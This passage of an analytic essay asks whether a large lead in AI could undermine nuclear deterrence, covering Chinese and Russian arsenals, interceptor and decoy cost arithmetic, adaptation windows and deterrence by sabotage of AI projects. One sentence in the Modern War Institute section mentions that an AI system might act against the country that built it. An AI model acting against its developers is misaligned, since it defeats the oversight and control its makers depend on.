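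The eventual size of China's arsenal would be better evidence. In the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, Green writes that his theory will have failed for China if Beijing stops well short of being able to destroy the United States as a society. The Pentagon projected in 2022 that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had 620 in January 2026, so it would have to add almost 100 a year to reach that number. It added about 20 in 2025, and at that rate it would have about 800 in 2035. One slow year proves little, especially since China still has many silos to fill, but a lasting slowdown would suggest that its leaders think a fairly modest arsenal is enough.

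The United States may react more strongly than China did. In their 2023 brief, Lieber and Press expected China's new missiles to push Washington towards loading one to two thousand more warheads if it kept its present planning rules. American planners will not let the force's survival depend on a quick decision or on submarines alone. Even in retaliation, they aim at military targets, many of which need more than one warhead. Lieber and Press estimate that a total of 1,000 weapons might be enough if the United States only needed 100 to survive and hit cities, but it needs many more to destroy hundreds of hardened sites after absorbing an attack. A government with these rules will act as if modest changes matter even if nobody in it believes a rival could disarm the country.

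### Russia's new weapons

Russia has developed unusual ways to deliver nuclear warheads, though it has not needed many more of them. In March 2018 President Putin presented several of these systems, including the Sarmat heavy missile, the Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo. He described them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the missile-defence treaty. In October 2025 Russia announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon.

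Existing American defences are much too small to justify this. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of the roughly 1,600 warheads that Russia keeps loaded on missiles, about 160 would remain, and the United States has only 44 interceptors for use against long-range missiles. Moscow must therefore have been worried about future defences or had other reasons. Work on what became Avangard began in the 1980s, when President Reagan was planning a shield in space. This supports Putin's explanation, but it also shows that a weapons programme can continue long after the threat that prompted it has faded.

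Russia seems to have had more than one motive for building these weapons. Burevestnik and Poseidon are far too slow to destroy American missiles in a surprise attack, but they could avoid defences designed to hit warheads in space, so they make sense mainly as a way to ensure that Russia could retaliate. Sarmat, a silo-based missile with many warheads, is more useful for striking first. Prestige may also have played a part, since Putin presented the weapons in a televised speech with animated films a few weeks before an election.

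Lieber and Press (2021), in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, a short summary of their book, would expect all of this. They point out that states compete because they fear losing a stalemate, and that some also want nuclear threats to deter conventional attacks. The second reason fits Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker than NATO's. But their explanation is broad enough to cover almost any new weapon, so Russia's purchases do little to test it. The purchases do show that a state with one of the two largest arsenals will pay a lot to protect itself against a threat that does not yet exist.

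### The monopoly that the United States did not use

President Truman's government did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. An advantage that large should have tempted it more than a small one would. Some Americans did propose a preventive war while the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1950, NSC 68, an official review of American strategy, rejected the idea.

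This case is a limited test because there was no Soviet nuclear force to disarm, so an attack would have aimed at factories, laboratories and cities. The United States had only a few dozen bombs as late as 1948, and the Soviet army might have responded by occupying Western Europe. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came, so leaders did not know how soon their monopoly would end. Truman's restraint shows that things other than fear of nuclear retaliation can prevent attacks, but it doesn't show what he would have done with several hundred bombs and good intelligence on the Soviet programme.

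The years after 1949 are more useful because the Soviet Union then had a small and vulnerable nuclear force. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that American leaders behaved very cautiously in 1950 and 1951, just after the Soviet test surprised them. Scholars disagree about how long the United States could have carried out a first strike without suffering terrible retaliation. Richard Betts thinks it never could after its nuclear monopoly ended, while Press thinks it could until the early 1960s. Trachtenberg and Gavin found that the Kennedy administration believed it had an advantage until shortly before the president's death.

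That belief affected what leaders would consider. According to Long and Green, Kennedy ordered a plan for a first strike after satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had no working force of long-range missiles. He had this information during the Berlin crisis of 1961, but he did not order an attack then or over Cuba a year later. The American advantage in both crises was far greater than what a few more percentage points of accuracy would give either side today.

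## Whether a large lead in AI could end mutual vulnerability

Some people expect artificial intelligence to give one country an advantage over its rivals at least as large as the one Kennedy had. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as capable people, and superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all of it. The only country with either could set millions of artificial researchers to work on sensors, interceptors and cyberweapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some writers think such a country could take over the world.

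Whether those writers are right depends on three questions that people often treat as one. Would other states' nuclear weapons limit what the leader in AI could force on them? Could AI remove that limit? And do small leads in AI eventually stop mattering, as Brodie expected of small leads in nuclear weapons?

### What an AI leader could impose while deterrence holds

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that AI would not let a country dictate to rivals that can still retaliate. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times North Korea's economic strength. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea has given way on matters it considers vital. Superior technology does not guarantee political control even over opponents without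 nuclear weapons, as the United States learned in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, largely agree but make a big exception for conflicts over third countries. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war only over things it values enough to risk its own destruction. American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that those weapons could stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country with much better AI could expect to win conventional wars over third countries, and might start more of them. On their view, if the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

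*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this kind of advantage "subnuclear dominance." It contrasts this with a "strategic monopoly," in which one country no longer faces the threat of retaliation and can decide its rivals' fate.

An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, describes how an AI leader might get much of what it wants without a strategic monopoly, by making a series of demands that are each too small to be worth a nuclear war. By the earlier formula for resolve, a government that values the prize at a hundredth of what it would lose in a war can accept a 1 percent risk of war to keep it. If its rival asks for a tenth of the prize at a time, the government can accept only a 0.1 percent risk over each tenth. It might then give up in ten steps what it would have defended as a whole. Jervis's answer was that even a limited demand raises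 the question of what comes next, so a sensible government would not judge the first tenth by itself. The essay also notes that nobody can reliably predict which demand will be one too many, because that depends on domestic politics, personal honour and a leader's fears for the regime.

A reader's comment on the essay suggests that automation could make retaliation less frightening. A country that relied mainly on AI might recover from an attack that would once have ruined it, because it could spread its computers over many sites and restore destroyed AI systems from copies. This would weaken deterrence even if the other side's missiles remained secure, because deterrence depends on what damage the attacker considers unacceptable. Most leaders would presumably still want to avoid losing their cities, but the essay's author replied that leaders who no longer needed their citizens' labour might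 take more risks with those citizens' lives.

### Why a disarming strike might stay out of reach

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, largely because submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find and warheads are hard to tell from decoys. They also point out that a defender can protect itself without good AI by putting netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit, so an attacker gains little from knowing exactly where they are.

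Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To attack, he would have to believe that the system had detected every deception, and then launch hundreds or thousands of warheads. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, while the harm from letting a rival win the AI race is much harder to picture. This should make them more cautious about attacking than a simple comparison of the stakes would suggest.

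According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks defenders could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Goldstein and Salib are less sure. They note that a nuclear warhead needs no computer and that a missile can fly with technology from the 1950s, so an AI would find little to hack in the weapons. But they think an AI might be able to attack the systems that carry the launch order.

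They also describe what governments might do if they came to doubt their own forces. A president who feared assassination by drones could let more people order a launch. A government could build a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels it at regular intervals. At the extreme, it could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a related threat to explode bombs at home and contaminate the attacker's country with fallout. He thinks it might deter, but the bombs would sit at fixed sites that an attacker could hit first, and they would do by far the most harm to the country that set them off. Mutual vulnerability could therefore survive AI but become much more dangerous, because each of these measures makes an accidental war more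 likely.

### The price of a disarming strike

The most detailed case that AI could end mutual vulnerability is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. By the mid-2030s, he argues, automated research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The country with the best AI could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors all at once.

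Pimpale supports the tenfold figure with the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. Nearly all of this is office work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent pays for a mixture of physical labour, engineering, materials and parts. If AI reduced the cost of all the office work to zero and changed nothing else, the companies' total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the remaining costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks they could fall a long way, because the price of a part includes the cost of its maker's own office work. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may be worth only a few thousand. This argument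 is good for specialised parts but weaker for fuel, metal and welding.

The price of an interceptor matters because of the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A country that wants to be safe from retaliation must then spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends on missiles, and it will not be able to keep up. If AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the country spends only ten cents for every dollar and can keep up.

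Decoys change this result because an interceptor fired at a decoy is wasted. Suppose a decoy costs $10,000 (an invented figure) and the defence fires one interceptor at every object it can't rule out as a warhead.

| Interceptor price | Decoys with each missile | Cost of missile and decoys | Cost of interceptors | Interceptor spending per dollar of missile spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | $1 million | $10 million | $10.00 |
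| $100,000 | None | $1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| $100,000 | 9 | $1.09 million | $1 million | $0.92 |
| $100,000 | 30 | $1.3 million | $3.1 million | $2.38 |
| $100,000 | 30, of which the defence recognises 27 | $1.3 million | $400,000 | $0.31 |

With nine decoys the two sides spend about the same, and with thirty the missile's owner again spends less. Each extra decoy costs $10,000 and uses up a $100,000 interceptor, so the defence would have to recognise nine out of ten extra decoys to break even on them. The advantage therefore depends as much on whether AI can identify decoys as on whether it can make interceptors cheap. Winter-Levy doubts that AI can identify them reliably, because a program has to learn from examples and rivals have good reason to hide their decoys or stage misleading missile tests. But a missile has room for only a limited number of decoys.

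Interceptors in orbit can hit a missile before it releases its decoys, but the defence needs far more of them. By the earlier formula, if the missiles burn for 190 seconds and the defence takes 30 seconds to react, it needs about 270 interceptors for each missile in a group launched together. At $100,000 each, that is $27 million of interceptors for each $1 million missile. But a country that strikes first only has to intercept the missiles that survive its strike. If the strike destroys 90 percent of them, the other side must buy ten missiles for each one that survives, at a cost of $10 million. If the strike destroys 97 percent, each surviving missile costs the other side about $33 million, which is more than the interceptors needed to stop it.

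Pimpale's forecasts for actual interceptors are less dramatic than his example. He expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from about $70 million to about $3 million, which is still thirty times the figure in the example. Each interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual work and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. Together they would cost $24 million, just over a quarter of today's $91 million. To cut the cost further, the country would have to keep several interceptors at each site and put several small interceptors on each rocket, as he proposes. However, a real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million, which helps his case.

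Pimpale estimates that a constellation of 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. At the $22 million per satellite that the CBO assumes, the same constellation would cost $2.2 trillion. If each satellite lasted five years, replacements would cost about $4 billion a year at his prices and $440 billion a year at the CBO's, more than half of what he gives as the American defence budget. Even a tenfold saving on the CBO's figure would leave a cost of $220 billion for the constellation. Pimpale says the central uncertainty is whether these savings will appear.

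### What AI has sped up so far

The evidence for faster research is strongest in software. Pimpale cites a benchmark from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete on its own. He reports that the best systems of early 2026 could complete tasks that take a person an hour, with a success rate of about 80 percent, and that the length of tasks they could complete was growing exponentially. Such figures go out of date within months. His June article says that AI systems have made discoveries in mathematics and physics and that Anthropic, a leading developer, is training its models in electrical engineering. But he writes that current models are poor at visual and physical reasoning, which hardware design requires. He blames a lack of training data and expects developers to fix the problem once doing so is profitable.

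Experts have forecast much larger effects. Rendall and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The sceptics they cite reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

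The slow stages of a weapons programme limit how much AI can speed it up. Suppose design and analysis take 60 percent of the programme's time, and building and testing take the other 40 percent. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the programme would take 46 percent as long, so it would move about 2.2 times as fast. If the design work took no time, the programme would still be only 2.5 times as fast. Pimpale accepts that research would at some point have to wait for people to run experiments. To double the pace of a programme and keep it doubled, AI would have to remove half of its total time. None of the examples above shows that AI has done this for a satellite or a missile.

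### Whether the defender can adapt in time

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. If it does, that state faces a window of vulnerability. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which the United States acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its forces. In reality, such weapons arrived slowly enough for the other side to respond.

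Let *b* be the time the attacker needs from starting to build a capability until it could use it, *d* the time before the defender notices, and *r* the time the defender then needs to respond. The window lasts for

*d* + *r* − *b*,

and never opens if that is below zero. Pimpale expects effective missile defence to take three to five years to build, even with advanced AI. Suppose it takes four and the defender notices after one. If the defender can answer with decoys in two years, no window opens. If it needs a new class of submarine, it is in serious trouble. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. An eleven-year response would leave a window of eight years. And if AI halved the attacker's building time to two years, even the decoys would arrive a year late.

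The defender's slowest programmes are therefore a good guide to its safety only if it has no quicker responses. The scenario Pimpale considers most feasible is a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison. The attacker would then know where nearly all their nuclear forces were, except the few submarines at sea. Missiles from the attacker's own submarines could arrive in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders might need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply. But a government that feared an attack could send out more launchers and submarines within weeks, and the attacker would then have to find mobile targets, which is much harder.

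It also matters whether the defender can see the gain coming. Rivals would notice new satellites or seabed sensors, but Winter-Levy warns that they might not notice if a country used AI to get more out of the images and signals it already collected. In that case *b* is close to zero and *d* could be years. Pimpale suggests that a country might also disguise what it builds, for example by passing off weapons in orbit as a space data centre, although a single spy could expose the plan.

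Secret AI analysis can't recover what the sensors never recorded. It would probably help most with intercepted communications. American analysts studied Soviet crews' code words in the 1980s, and AI might do the same work in days. The attacker could test some of the software's conclusions in peacetime by checking whether a launcher turned up where the software had predicted, but it could not test how launchers would behave once their crews expected an attack. A leader might therefore have good reason to trust the system on an ordinary day but much less reason to trust it in a crisis.

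Winter-Levy also expects armed forces to absorb new technology slowly. An attacker would have to test its systems, rewrite its plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming its rival. This is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would lead to an attack within weeks. The argument is weaker over several years, because the defender's bureaucracy is slow too, and the defender cannot start adapting until it notices the danger.

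### AI and deception

Edward Geist, whose earlier work with Andrew Lohn stressed what rivals believe about AI, has since argued that AI may help hiders more than seekers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that AI will reveal an opponent's weapons. Geist thinks it may instead act as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective, which would let nuclear deterrence hold. According to Winter-Levy, Geist also argues that some of the attacker's problems may be too hard for even an extremely advanced AI to compute.

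According to an article from the Modern War Institute, such a machine could insert fake images into a satellite feed or supply misleading data to an automated detection system. Underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine. The article cites Ukraine, where both armies have used large numbers of decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar echo of real equipment to make the enemy waste ammunition.

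It is unclear how much decoys and faked signals would help a country that was well behind in AI, because they would have to fool a better program than any it could test them on. A physical decoy that looks and moves exactly like a launcher might still work, since the program would have little to detect. A faked signal is riskier because the attacker's AI might find a flaw that the defender's AI had missed. The attacker could also use deception, for example by convincingly faking an officer's voice to confuse the people who pass on the order to retaliate.

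Geist calls the consequences of a world full of deception far from obvious, and he does not claim that such a world would be stable in the usual sense. The Modern War Institute article predicts two opposite effects. Governments that can't tell how secure they are may build more weapons and spy more aggressively. But a government that can't trust its information about the enemy's forces has less reason to strike first.

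### Which countries are most exposed

Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike of this kind. He treats Russia only as a possible target because it has no significant AI industry and probably can't create one soon. He expects its armed forces to rely on freely available models several years behind the best. Russia looks much safer than China if we count only missiles and submarines, so his argument reverses the usual ranking of the two countries.

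*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China even if it reached AGI first. China could use its own AI to improve its forces, and American doubts about a first strike would give it time to do so. Russia could also gain time but might have no useful way to use it. However, it could buy or receive help from China, which would not want the United States to be able to disarm its neighbour. According to the essay, the small nuclear powers would probably be the easiest to disarm, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on others for trade and supplies. This fits what Lieber and Press say about weak countries, but it is a judgement that the essay does not support with modelling.

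A country that destroyed its rival's nuclear forces might still face retaliation from the rival's allies. Pimpale notes that Britain and France have promised to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on themselves, so China would also have to consider their submarines. He is unsure whether the two countries would keep that promise once American forces were gone.

### Whether AI has its own second strike

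Small leads in nuclear weapons lose their value because the side that is behind can still destroy the side that is ahead. For the same to be true of AI, a country that lost the race would need a capability that survived its rival's success and could do unacceptable damage. Cyberweapons hidden in the leader's power grid might qualify for a while, but better AI would help the leader find them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the AI race has no equivalent of a second-strike capability. In the paper's model of a nuclear standoff, a country that waits will survive as long as it can retaliate, and the more destructive a war would be, the more a country must expect to gain before it strikes first. For the AI race, the paper assumes that the first country to control an AGI will dominate the other in every field, so the loser can't retaliate. Waiting doesn't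 make a catastrophe less likely either, because the rival may go ahead anyway. In the model, therefore, neither side has a reason to hold back, even if the technology is extremely dangerous.

That conclusion follows from assuming total dominance. If the loser still has submarines that nobody can find, it can retaliate with the weapons it already owns. Goldstein and Salib therefore think that nuclear deterrence is a more important part of the AI race than AGI itself. The existing nuclear second strike may be the best candidate for an AI second strike, and if AI destroyed it, there would be no obvious replacement.

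A small lead in AI could also grow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a country uses its AI to develop better AI, until it is practically impossible for others to catch up. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, a country seven months ahead is about 1.5 times as capable as its rival. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, a seven-month lead would make it 128 times as capable. Nuclear forces have no similar feedback loop, because warheads cannot be used to design new warheads.

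The lead may not last that long. Pimpale notes that after OpenAI introduced a model that reasons through a problem step by step, other American developers and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon released their own. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. But governments may guard their methods more closely once they see them as military secrets. Relying on copying a rival's AI also differs from having a secure second strike, which protects a country without requiring it to catch up.

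The Modern War Institute article lists other ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. The first atomic bombs had an immediate, visible effect, while technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took decades to spread through economies. Private companies lead AI development, and some publish their models for anyone to use. An AI system might also act against the country that built it, a danger with no real counterpart in a warhead. Slow adoption would give rivals more time to respond, and published models would help them catch up.

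### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival countries can deter one another without a second strike. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, the others would sabotage its project before it succeeded. They could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a new model and go as far as bombing the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to agree on steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

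Deterrence by sabotage has some strengths. AI projects seem easy to disrupt. Pimpale cites unconfirmed reports that in 2024 a single intern at the Chinese company ByteDance ruined his colleagues' training runs for months before anyone caught him. Rivals would also have reason to act, because they would fear both a competitor that controlled a superintelligence and one that lost control of it. A government threatening sabotage therefore would not have to convince anyone that it would commit suicide for revenge, which was always the weak point of nuclear threats.

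However, sabotage only works before the rival succeeds, whereas a submarine can retaliate after an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it. Getting that visibility would be hard. In 1949, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute article predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. A government that waits for proof may act too late, while one that acts on suspicion may start a conflict over a project that posed no threat. In this respect, the threat of sabotage is closer to launch on warning than to a secure second strike.

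The delay may also be too short. Pimpale estimates that several kinds of cyberattack together might set a project back by several months. That could cancel a seven-month lead but would do little about a two-year lead. Destroying data centres would make it harder to train new models, but the leader could still run its existing ones, which takes far fewer computers. He concludes that sabotage works only early in a race, before the leader has used its AI to build weapons, which is when rivals feel least threatened and have the weakest case for sabotage.

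If the leading country protected its AI projects well against cyberattack, its rivals could sabotage them only by physical attack. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington. Early-warning systems don't show whether an incoming missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an attack on the data centres could look like an attempt to kill the American leadership. Moving them to remote areas, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would reduce this danger, but the victim could still treat an attack as an act of war. The threat of sabotage would then depend on the victim's fear of nuclear escalation, which is the form of deterrence that AI was supposed to have put in doubt.

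A lagging country could try to negotiate instead, but Pimpale thinks it would get poor terms. A leader that expects its advantage to grow will accept only terms better than what it could impose later, so its demands will seem out of proportion to the present gap. The leader would also have to show that it would not break the agreement once it was stronger. He suggests that it could deposit valuable military technology or AI models, to be released to its rival if it cheated. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses guarantees that a country's AI projects will not undermine others' nuclear deterrents, even if the wider balance of power shifts. Such a promise would restrict the leader less than a halt to AI development, because it could keep the economic gains. But much of the work useful for finding hidden launchers is also useful for finding lost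 ships and stolen lorries, so an inspector might struggle to tell which a program was for.
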